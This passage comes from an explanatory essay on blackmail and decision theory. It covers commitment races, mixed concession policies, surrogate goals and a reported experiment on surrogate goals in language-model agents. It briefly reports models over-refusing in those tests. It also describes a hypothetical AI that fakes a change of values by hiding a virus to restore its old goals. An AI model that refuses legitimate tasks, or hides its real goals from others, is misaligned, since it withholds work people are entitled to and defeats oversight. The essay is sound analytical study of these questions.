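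Schwarz admits that this won't persuade anyone who disagrees, because neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. He also questions whether functional agents really do better. Among people who have already received a threat, those who pay end up better off. Functional agents do better only if we also count the threats they never receive. Schwarz thinks it is reasonable to count these, since an engineer trying to build a successful agent would. But the engineer would also have to know what situations the agent would face. If someone were determined to punish functional agents and reward causal ones, the engineer should build a causal one.

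Yudkowsky and Soares answer this last point by limiting their claim to fair problems, in which the result depends only on what the agent does or would do, not on how it decides. They concede that they have no precise definition of fairness. Even with one, the limit would help Bob less than it would help a philosopher, because Bob can't choose to meet only fair adversaries.

Schwarz also objects that the theory is incomplete. A functional agent has to imagine a mathematical function giving a different output from the one it gives, which is like imagining that 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false equation, so the agent needs some other way to work out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that finding one is an open problem. The simple blackmail cases don't require a general solution, because they specify exactly how the blackmailer responds to each policy.

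He suggests that a simpler way to build an agent that resists blackmail is to change what it wants. Suppose Bob is so proud that giving in to Alice would feel as bad to him as losing D dollars. Faced with the machine, he gets 0 by refusing and 9,000 − D by paying. If D is more than 9,000, he refuses even if he follows causal decision theory. If Alice knows how proud he is, she never builds the machine, and he keeps his $10,000.

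Pride of this kind deters blackmail in the same way as a commitment or a functional decision theory, and it has the same weakness. If Alice has misjudged Bob and the machine is already running, he loses all his money. The proud Bob still prefers this to paying, whereas a Bob who had merely blocked his account would regret having done so.

### Threateners who do not look

All of these defences work by changing what the threatener expects, so they do nothing against a threatener who has no expectations about this particular victim. Suppose Alice has a machine and a button for everyone in town, and sends out her demands without finding out anything about anybody. She gains $1,000 from each person who pays and loses $500 on each who refuses. If f is the fraction of people who pay, she makes a profit when

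1,000f > 500(1 − f),

or f > 1/3. In a town where half the people pay, Bob's determination to refuse won't keep the demand from his door, and it will cost him everything he has. In a town where only a quarter pay, he is safe, and so are the people who would have paid.

A functional agent that knows Alice never looked at it should pay, because no output of its decision procedure would have prevented the threat. But if agents pay only threateners who haven't predicted them, a clever threatener will avoid learning anything about her victims. An agent could refuse her too, hoping that she would foresee this when deciding whether to look. It would be relying on her having thought about agents like it in general, though not about that agent in particular.

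The defences also don't work on someone who wants to carry out the threat, like the blackmailer who would happily kill the five anyway. If Alice would pay $500 to see Bob ruined but would leave him alone for $1,000, refusing to pay loses Bob his only chance of stopping her.

### Who gets to go first

Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs that can read each other's code. If Bob has a policy of refusing threats, Alice can see that threatening him is pointless, so he may be safe. But Bob can also see whether Alice will carry out her threats, and may give in if she will. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats both outcomes as equally plausible at first glance, and finds no obvious solution even for two programs that can simulate each other perfectly.

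One way to model the situation is to let Alice choose among four tactics, and to let Bob respond to whichever she picks.

| Alice's tactic | Bob's best response | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press only if he refuses | Pay | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Press only if he pays | Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Press whatever he does | Either | $9,500 or $10,500 | $0 |
| Never press | Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 |

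Alice simulates Bob's response to each tactic and picks the one in the top row. She wins because she compares her options while Bob treats her tactic as fixed. The payoffs don't determine which of them can do this. If Bob compared his own policies while Alice treated each one as fixed, he would find that he keeps $10,000 by refusing and $9,000 by paying, so he would refuse. If both tried to do this, Alice's program would simulate Bob's, which would simulate Alice's, and neither would finish.

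So we can't settle the matter by saying that a rational Bob would refuse or that a rational Alice would insist. A commitment to carry out threats has the same logical form as a commitment to ignore them, and any argument that one should prevail works just as well for the other. Knowing which program was written first doesn't settle it either. If Bob were already programmed to ignore any commitment Alice had made, her commitment wouldn't move him, even if she made it years before he heard of her.

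Being the better predictor can be a disadvantage. Suppose a machine can predict Bob perfectly, but he can't understand its code. Bob can commit to refusing and be sure the machine will predict this, but the machine can't show him that it has committed to anything. It has to take his policy as given, much as Bob had to take Alice's.

If whoever commits first wins, everyone has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* treats blackmail as a game of this kind. In its example, the victim loses 2 and the blackmailer gains 1 if the victim gives in,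 but both lose 10 if neither backs down. Since every player can see the advantage of committing, each may decide always to commit, and two players who do this will get the worst outcome for both.

With these payoffs, committing without knowing whether the other side has already committed is much riskier for the victim than for the threatener. Suppose Alice has to decide whether to start the machine without knowing whether Bob has blocked his account. She gains $1,000 if he hasn't and loses $500 if he has, so she should start it if she thinks the chance that he has is below two-thirds. Now suppose Bob has to decide whether to block his account without knowing whether the machine is already running. If it isn't, blocking the account saves him the $1,000 Alice would have taken. If it is, blocking the account costs him an extra $9,000, because he loses $10,000 instead of $1,000. He should therefore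 block it only if he thinks the chance that the machine is running is below one in ten.

Bob could offset Alice's threat with a counterthreat. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, he also gets a button, which would cost Alice $2,000 and himself $1,000. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat effectively costs her $2,500. She should then build the machine only if she thinks the chance that he has blocked his account is below about 29 per cent. But Bob has no selfish reason to press his button after she has ruined him, so he has to commit to that too.

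He might also commit to refusing every threat except those from people who committed before he did. This would save him from the crash, but it would reward Alice for committing early or for convincing him that she had.

Thinking longer would help both sides avoid such mistakes, but Kokotajlo points out that each has a reason to commit before the other has finished thinking. He imagines two advanced AI systems that independently resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. Both consider it bullying to demand more than a fair share, but they use different formulas for what is fair. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and their commitments force them into a war that neither wanted. He doesn't claim that this outcome is likely, but he thinks software could make such commitments more easily than people can. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used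 to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy but, luckily for her, couldn't commit to doing it.

### Sincere refusal

A maximiser who wants a reputation for refusing threats has to build a machine, block an account, or adopt an unusual decision theory. Someone who sincerely believes that giving in is wrong needs none of these, because he refuses when the demand comes and isn't tempted to reconsider because the threat has already been made.

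Athanasiou, London and Zollman examine this advantage with a bargaining game in *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers*. One player proposes how to divide a dollar, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player they call the Hobbesian, who measures everything by what it brings him, accepts any offer above zero. A player they call the Kantian is happy to take less than half but rejects an offer so low that accepting it would be degrading. In one of their examples, a plumber normally charges $50 an hour and would take $25 on an empty day. When a rich neighbour offers him $6 because he knows the plumber has nothing else to do, the plumber stays at home and watches television, which he doesn't enjoy.

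A proposer who knows he is facing a Kantian makes a better offer, so the Kantian ends up with more money by caring about dignity instead. A Hobbesian who wants the same offers might decide to adopt the Kantian's values. Athanasiou and colleagues argue that this fails in a game played only once, because someone who took up dignity for the money will remember why and accept a low offer.

A Hobbesian can profit from being mistaken for a Kantian. Suppose a proposer is dividing a dollar with someone, Kantians reject anything below 30 cents, and he can't tell the two types apart. If he offers 30 cents, he keeps 70 for certain. If he offers almost nothing, he keeps nearly the whole dollar with a Hobbesian and gets nothing with a Kantian. He should therefore offer 30 cents if more than about 30 per cent of people are Kantians, and Hobbesians then get 30 cents too. In repeated games, Hobbesians do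 best to behave like Kantians and publicly renounce their own values, but this also works only if some people really are Kantians. Athanasiou and colleagues conclude that Hobbesians have reasons to encourage sincere Kantianism in other people, and even to write it into law.

Refusing an insulting offer is much cheaper than refusing a blackmailer. The Kantian gives up a few cents and the plumber gives up a day's poor wages, but Bob gives up $9,000 when he defies the machine. Athanasiou and colleagues consider the objection that a Kantian in desperate need might accept an insulting offer without degrading himself. They doubt that he should accept, but their model can allow for it. Like an exception for catastrophes, this would give a blackmailer a way to exploit him, since she can create the desperate need herself.

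The principle also has to forbid giving the blackmailer what he demands. Few deontologists think it is wrong to hand over money under threat, so the typical deontologist is no more committed to refusing Alice, Jones or the Mugger than Bob is before he calls his bank. He would have to add a rule against giving in. If he added it for its good effects, he would be in the same position as the Hobbesian who took up dignity for financial reasons.

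A sincere principle is also less flexible than a chosen commitment. A maximiser who can choose his commitments could block payments to Alice, who checks her victims' accounts, and stay free to pay a stranger who doesn't. A man who thinks that giving in is always wrong refuses them both, and the stranger ruins him. He may not count this as a loss by his own standards, because he did what he thought right, but he ends up with as little money as a maximiser who committed too late.

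Sincerity also helps people who make threats. The Mugger's deontology made his first threat believable, whereas an ordinary egoist would have had to hire the thug from the start. If Alice believed she had a duty to do whatever she said she would, she could tell Bob what she was going to do at noon without building her machine.

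## Rules against giving in to blackmail, and what they change

Anyone who adopts a rule against giving in to blackmail needs some way of recognising blackmail. Bob's bank can block payments to Alice because he has given it her name, but if he asked it to block payments to blackmailers in general, it would need some way of recognising them.

LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* uses "blackmail" only for threats to reveal information and calls the wider category extortion. The narrower meaning is easier to apply, but a rule based on it would still allow Bob to pay Alice, because she is threatening to press a button rather than reveal information.

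### Threats and hard bargains

In *The Blackmail Equation*, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him, although the scandal would hurt him as much as her. He has no reason to reveal it except to get her money, and she would be better off if he couldn't make such threats.

Suppose the Countess owns the left sandal of a valuable pair, and the Baron sees the right one in a shop. He has no use for it, but he buys it before she can and offers it to her at a much higher price. Again he has acted only to get her money, and again she would be better off if he had been unable to do so, because she would have bought the sandal at the shop's price. Yet most people would call him a sharp dealer rather than a blackmailer.

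He could gain the same hold over her in other ways. If he already owned the shop and had promised its contents to charity, he could cancel the donation. He could order a new sandal from the only craftsman able to make one, who would then be too busy to serve the Countess. Or he could acquire the sandal innocently and resolve to take no less than twenty pieces of silver, though he would gain by selling it for one. A rule against giving in has to specify which of these offers the Countess should refuse.

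The usual test is whether paying leaves the target better off than some baseline, as in a trade, or worse off, as in a threat. The difficulty is choosing the baseline, as five cases show:

- **Child:** a passer-by who doesn't care about a drowning child will save her only if her father pays $1,000.
- **Sandal:** the Baron buys the sandal to resell it to the Countess.
- **Theft:** a witness who wouldn't otherwise bother to report a theft asks the thief to pay for his silence.
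- **Mortgage:** a bank will repossess a house unless the owner keeps up her payments.
- **Windows:** a vandal who enjoys breaking windows offers to spare a householder's for $10.

| Baseline | Child | Sandal | Theft | Mortgage | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary would do if nobody could pay him | Trade | Threat | Threat | Trade | Trade |
| The adversary does nothing | Trade | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
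| What the adversary ought to do | Threat | Trade | Trade | Trade | Threat |
| The adversary never existed | Trade | Threat | Threat | Trade | Threat |
| *Most people's view* | *Threat* | *Trade* | *Threat* | *Trade* | *Threat* |

Every baseline misclassifies at least one case. The baseline in the top row also gives adversaries an incentive to change what they want. If a blackmailer can make himself enjoy breaking windows, his threats count as offers under that baseline, and a rule against giving in to threats no longer covers them.

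The baseline of what the adversary ought to do fails only in the theft case. The witness ought to go to the police, so a witness who charges for silence seems to be selling the thief a favour. But the baseline works only for people who agree about duties. When firefighters strike, they and the city may each accuse the other of holding the public to ransom.

Another test is whether the target would gain if everyone knew she would refuse. The Countess would gain if the Baron knew she would never pay for his silence. The house owner wouldn't gain if the bank had known she would never pay her mortgage, because it wouldn't have lent her the money. But the Countess would also gain if the Baron knew she would never pay more than the shop's price for a sandal, so this test counts many hard bargains as threats.

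Perhaps people call a proposal blackmail because they already sense that they shouldn't go along with it. If so, "don't give in to blackmail" means only "refuse what you should refuse", and the hard part is deciding which proposals those are. A person may do this well by instinct, but the designer of a machine has to state the criteria explicitly.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) raises this problem for an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to reason about as many subjects as a person can. In one example, two players must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one refuses to take less than $80. This resembles blackmail, but it is hard to say how it differs from reasonably asking for $50, or from a barista refusing to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The machine might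 also want to stay free to bribe some of its enemies to become allies.

### Flat refusal

The simplest rule is to refuse every threat. It protects Bob the same way his instruction to the bank does, but he loses all $10,000 if Alice builds her machine anyway. A public rule can be easier to keep. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which has a public policy of never meeting terrorists' ransom demands and would lose credibility by breaking it.

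A rule against giving in to blackmail can be exploited if it is badly worded. Suppose Bob is about to sell his shop, and a rival who wants to stop the sale threatens to smash the windows unless Bob sells. If Bob's rule forbids him to do what a threatener demands, he has to keep the shop, so the rival gets his way by demanding the opposite of what he wants. Bob should instead do whatever he would have done without the threat, which is to sell the shop. But working out what he would have done may be hard if he has been under threat for years.

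An adversary can also disguise a threat as something that nobody could deter. A driver should swerve to avoid a falling boulder, because refusing to swerve won't make boulders fall less often. But if someone rolled the boulder down the hill to make drivers swerve, a flat refuser should drive on. Alice therefore has a reason to make her machine look like an accident, or to send a clerk who has no authority to discuss terms and can truthfully say that the decision isn't his. The refuser can try to trace the clerk's demand back to the person who sent him. But if it wrongly concludes that someone caused a natural landslide, it will refuse to swerve and hit the rocks.

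### Conceding some of the time

Bob doesn't have to refuse every time to deter Alice. Let q be the probability that he pays once her machine is running. Alice profits on average only if q is more than 1/3. This is the same threshold as when she sent demands to a whole town, but q now depends only on Bob, and he can choose it. If he pays 30 per cent of the time, Alice loses an average of $50 per threat.

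More generally, if the adversary demands C and would lose K by carrying out the threat, she gains an average of qC − (1 − q)K. The target can deter her by keeping this below zero, which means keeping q below

K / (C + K).

In *The Blackmail Equation*, the Countess loses 10 if she pays the Baron and 100 if he reveals the affair. The Baron gains 10 if she pays and loses 100 if he reveals it, so she can pay up to ten times in eleven without making the threat profitable for him.

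| Target's policy | Threatener's average gain | Target's average loss if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Bob always pays | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Bob pays 30% of the time | −$50 | $7,300 |
| Bob never pays | −$500 | $10,000 |
| The Countess always pays | 10 | 10 |
| The Countess pays 90% of the time | −1 | 19 |
| The Countess never pays | −100 | 100 |

Paying only some of the time helps the Countess much more than it helps Bob, because the Baron has so much to lose by carrying out his threat. If she were certain to pay, he could commit himself to burning down his palace as well as revealing the affair, since he would never have to do either. If she might refuse, each extra harm he would suffer by carrying out the threat makes it a worse bet for him.

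The same method works for hard bargains. Suppose the fair split of $100 is $50 each, and the other player insists on $80. If the target agrees slightly less than five times in eight, the other player averages just under $50, so he does no better than if he had asked for half. If he sincerely thinks $55 is fair, the target can accept about nine times in ten, so they will usually reach a deal. The target no longer needs to decide whether a demand is blackmail, but it does need a view of what is fair.

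The target also has to know what carrying out the threat would cost the adversary, who has a reason to mislead it. Suppose pressing the button would frighten Alice's other victims, which is worth $400 to her. That reduces her real cost from $500 to $100, so she profits if Bob pays more than one time in eleven. If he still thinks her cost is $500 and pays 30 per cent of the time, she makes an average of $230 per threat. A target that knows nothing about the adversary's costs can't safely concede at all.

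Alice could also repeat her demand before noon. If Bob drew a new random number each time, three demands would raise his chance of paying from 30 to about 66 per cent. So he must draw only once for each threat, and recognise an old threat when she words it differently. He must also keep to the result, even when it is to refuse and he could save $9,000 by paying anyway, because he stands to lose $10,000.

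### A penalty for giving in

The proud Bob refused Alice because giving in felt as bad to him as losing a large sum. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine might deliberately give itself the same aversion by changing its utility function to include a heavy penalty for giving in.

They argue that a rational machine changes its utility function only if it expects to do better under its current one. A machine whose utility function counts only paperclips would add the penalty if it expected fewer blackmailers to interfere with its paperclips as a result. Like Bob's pride, the penalty deters only blackmailers who know about it, so others must be able to see the change, at least in part.

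A finite penalty for giving in doesn't stop an adversary who asks for little enough or threatens enough harm. Suppose Bob's penalty is equivalent to losing $9,500. He refuses Alice's demand for $1,000, because paying would be equivalent to losing $10,500, which is more than the $10,000 he loses if he refuses. If she asks for $400 instead, paying is equivalent to losing only $9,900, so he pays.

Miller and colleagues hope that changing the machine's utility function could also protect it from Pascal's mugging. In their example, someone claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to rid it of paperclips. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real would make the machine give in. A fixed penalty for giving in wouldn't help, because the mugger could always make a bigger threat. The penalty would have to grow with the threat, or avoiding concessions would need lexical priority.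 But lexical priority would expose the machine to its own version of the sorcerer, a con man who could take all its money without threatening anyone, by selling it lessons in resisting pressure.

The machine would do even better if it could convince others that it had changed without changing. Others know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that does change but first hides a virus near its code, which will later restore its old goals. The changed machine doesn't want its old goals back, so it has to use resources to search for traps that its earlier self may have set.

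A blackmailer might also demand a change of values instead of money. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks make an alliance, and each changes its goals to give equal weight to both. A third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because the thumbtacks they expect to gain by avoiding war outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first machine now hates paperclips, although it approved of each change by the goals it had at the time. To prevent this, it should have made sure at the first change that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original goals.

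### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless when someone carries them out, not to discourage them. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines a woman who may face death threats. She makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who wants her money can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she survives.

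Bob could similarly have his money managed by an agent that minds Alice burning $500 of her own money as much as it minds losing his $10,000. Alice can then threaten to burn the $500, which costs her no more than pressing her button. If she burned it, the agent would consider that a disaster, but Bob wouldn't. Bob loses an average of $300 when she makes this threat if the agent pays 30 per cent of the time, instead of the $7,300 he would lose on average if she threatened to press the button.

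The agent has to take bonfires as seriously as it says it does. If it refused more often because Bob wouldn't really suffer, Alice would go back to using her button. Baumann thinks adopting a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive overall. Making them more attractive would invite more threats, but if they became less attractive, threateners might punish people for adopting surrogate goals by targeting something their victims really cared about.

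This balance is hard to strike when threateners have private information. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) studies threateners who know better than their targets how much they themselves would lose from each kind of threat, for example in reputation. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists such private information among the main obstacles.

Suppose pressing the button would cost some threateners $300 and others $500, and Bob can't tell them apart. If the alternative threat is to burn $500, the first group will keep threatening to press the button because that costs them less. Bob could instead have his agent mind the burning of $300 as much as the button being pressed, so that the first group has no reason to prefer the button. But this also makes threats cheaper for the second group. Threatening an agent that pays 30 per cent of the time loses them an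 average of $50 when carrying out the threat costs $500, but gains them an average of $90 when it costs $300. The threats are now harmless to Bob, but he gets more of them and pays more often.

An adversary might also threaten both goals at once. Baumann suggests making the surrogate goal unlimited, so that a threatener can make a bigger threat by threatening a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat of murder. If the threatener thinks the surrogate goal is a bluff, he will threaten the original goal, and the target is no worse off than before.

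After adopting the surrogate goal, the agent has reasons to hide it, delete it, or protect it with another surrogate. Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, thought this made the proposal fail. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of responding to threats to make spheres as if it cared about spheres.

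In an even more ambitious version, the agent adopts a surrogate goal whose violation would serve its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that makes itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies will attack it by making green paperclips. Baumann considers a similar scheme but thinks it would be especially fragile.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

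In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money exactly as the models would respond to ordinary threats.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost it. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

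In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, which don't matter to the victim, as often as to real ones, perhaps because people in their training data rarely make pointless threats. The researchers therefore wrote instructions that made the models' responses more varied and told the models not to give in to pointless threats.

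They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. The third split the task into three steps, each in a fresh conversation. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten scenario. As a result, the model didn't know when it responded that nobody would really get hurt. The fourth was the same, but used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

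The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, though the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned it in April 2024, two years before the paper's date, so the results may not hold for current models.

For each scenario, Oesterheld and colleagues usually sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. They then compared its response to the surrogate threat with its original response to the ordinary one. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not change the model's behavior in these scenarios.

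| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | About 1 to 5 points |

Fine-tuning the rewriting step made little difference overall. Fine-tuning and the three steps left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt changed them considerably. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more questions, but it didn't hurt GPT-4. The other methods had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three steps because they had the fewest side effects. With GPT-3.5, however, this method produced usable responses in only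 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

The experiments tested only how the target responds to threats, not whether an adversary would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it instead of the original. Because the models were supposed to treat both threats alike, an adversary would have had no reason to prefer the harmless one. The researchers suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but didn't test this.

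The models also had only two options, to give in or to refuse. A real restaurant owner might answer the rumours with his own advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a bonfire would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, which would come closer to measuring exposure.

### The same rule for both agents

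Suppose a pure welfare maximiser and the bare-hands agent both adopt flat refusal, which means that when someone threatens them, they do whatever they would have done without the threat. Suppose also that they use the same baseline to recognise threats, and that blackmailers know all this.

Most of the differences between the welfare maximiser and the deontologist disappear when both follow a rule against giving in to blackmail. Neither pays Alice, the Mugger or Jones, and neither will strangle a man's enemy because he threatens to kill five hostages. The welfare maximiser is now much like Bentham with his "Mugging-Restricted" theory, and it no longer needs a rule against strangling to refuse this threat.

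A welfare maximiser that refuses blackmail still needs a constraint against killing if a blackmailer can pass for someone like Jim's captain, who was going to kill anyway. If the baseline is what the captain would otherwise have done, he isn't making a threat, so the refusal rule doesn't apply. If he wants one captive strangled, the welfare maximiser does it and the constrained agent doesn't. A blackmailer can therefore get the welfare maximiser to kill his enemy by convincing it that he was always going to kill the five.

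The agents might not agree on a baseline either. A strict utilitarian thinks that everyone ought to do whatever is best overall. If its baseline were what people ought to do, it would treat the Baron's price as a threat whenever the Countess would benefit more from the sandal than he would from the money. A deontologist who thinks people may do as they like with their own property would treat the same offer as an ordinary sale.

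**Threats to third parties** again lead the agents to act differently, unless the rule is to always refuse. In the earlier example, the enemy's death was worth 10 to the blackmailer, and killing the five hostages would leave him 2 worse off. He gains on average only if his target obeys more than one time in six. A welfare maximiser could therefore deter him while obeying slightly less often than that. If he took the hostages anyway, about 4.3 people would die on average, compared with 5 if the maximiser always refused. The constrained agent can't accept even this small chance of strangling someone.

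A surrogate goal makes the difference between the two agents starker. Suppose both care as much about a certain bonfire of banknotes as about the deaths of five hostages, and neither has a refusal rule. The blackmailer can now threaten to light the bonfire unless the agent strangles an innocent man. If the welfare maximiser believes him, it will kill the man to save the banknotes, because a surrogate goal works only if the agent responds to the new threat as it would have responded to the real one. The constrained agent will refuse and let the money burn. So a surrogate goal protects the hostages when either agent refuses, but it doesn't protect anyone from what the blackmailer demands.

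A rule against ever paying blackmailers can trouble a deontologist more than a welfare maximiser. If Jones threatens to shoot Smith unless he is paid $20, both agents must refuse under the rule. The welfare maximiser can accept this if it expects the policy to save more lives than it loses. A deontologist who thinks he has a duty to rescue Smith for $20 may feel that he wrongs Smith by letting him die to discourage other gunmen. But if he makes an exception for cheap rescues, blackmailers will take hostages and demand small sums.

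Retaliation also separates the agents. If Bob is sure to press his own button in response, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500. He can then pay up to five times in seven without making the threat profitable, instead of one time in three. Suppose he pays 70 per cent of the time. If Alice threatens him anyway, his average loss is $4,000, counting the $1,000 it costs him each time he presses his button. Without the button, he could safely pay only about 30 per cent of the time, and his average loss would be $7,300.

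A deontologist who may harm people only to defend someone can't use the button, because by then Alice has already destroyed the money. A welfare maximiser wouldn't want to press it either, since that would destroy another $3,000 and bring nothing back. But it could bind itself in advance to retaliate if it expected the policy to prevent enough threats, while the deontologist would see that as binding himself to do wrong.

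A deontologist might have a less scrupulous friend who could make threats for him. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the Countess has a brother, an archduke, who could threaten to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. This protects her as long as the Baron has to take the Archduke's policy as given. As with hiring a strangler, whether a deontologist may ask for such help depends on whether his rule covers what others do on his behalf.

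Whether the amended welfare maximiser is still a utilitarian depends on why it refuses blackmail. If it chose refusal because that policy would produce the most welfare, it ranks outcomes as before. An act utilitarian would object that once a threat has arrived, refusing often produces less welfare than giving in, but a utilitarian who judges rules or policies needn't object.

If the agent's utility function penalises giving in to blackmail, the agent cares about something besides welfare. If two outcomes had the same total welfare, it would prefer the one in which it hadn't given in. It is then no longer a utilitarian, but it is still a consequentialist in the broad sense because it picks the outcome it ranks highest. By Miller and colleagues' reasoning, it may have had good utilitarian reasons for the change.

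The penalty could cover everyone's concessions or only the agent's own. If it covers everyone's, the agent has the guardian's weakness and may give in to a blackmailer who threatens to extort two neighbours who are sure to pay. If it covers only the agent's own, this threat fails, but the agent has an agent-relative aim much like a deontologist's.

Finally, suppose Jones is holding a pistol to Smith's head, and the agent has proof that Jones chose the house at random and that nobody will ever make another threat. Refusing can't deter anyone, so an agent that refuses only to protect welfare should pay the $20. An agent with a large enough penalty would still refuse, and so would a deontologist who thinks giving in is always wrong. If Jones had forged the proof, only the agent that cared purely about welfare would be tricked into paying.
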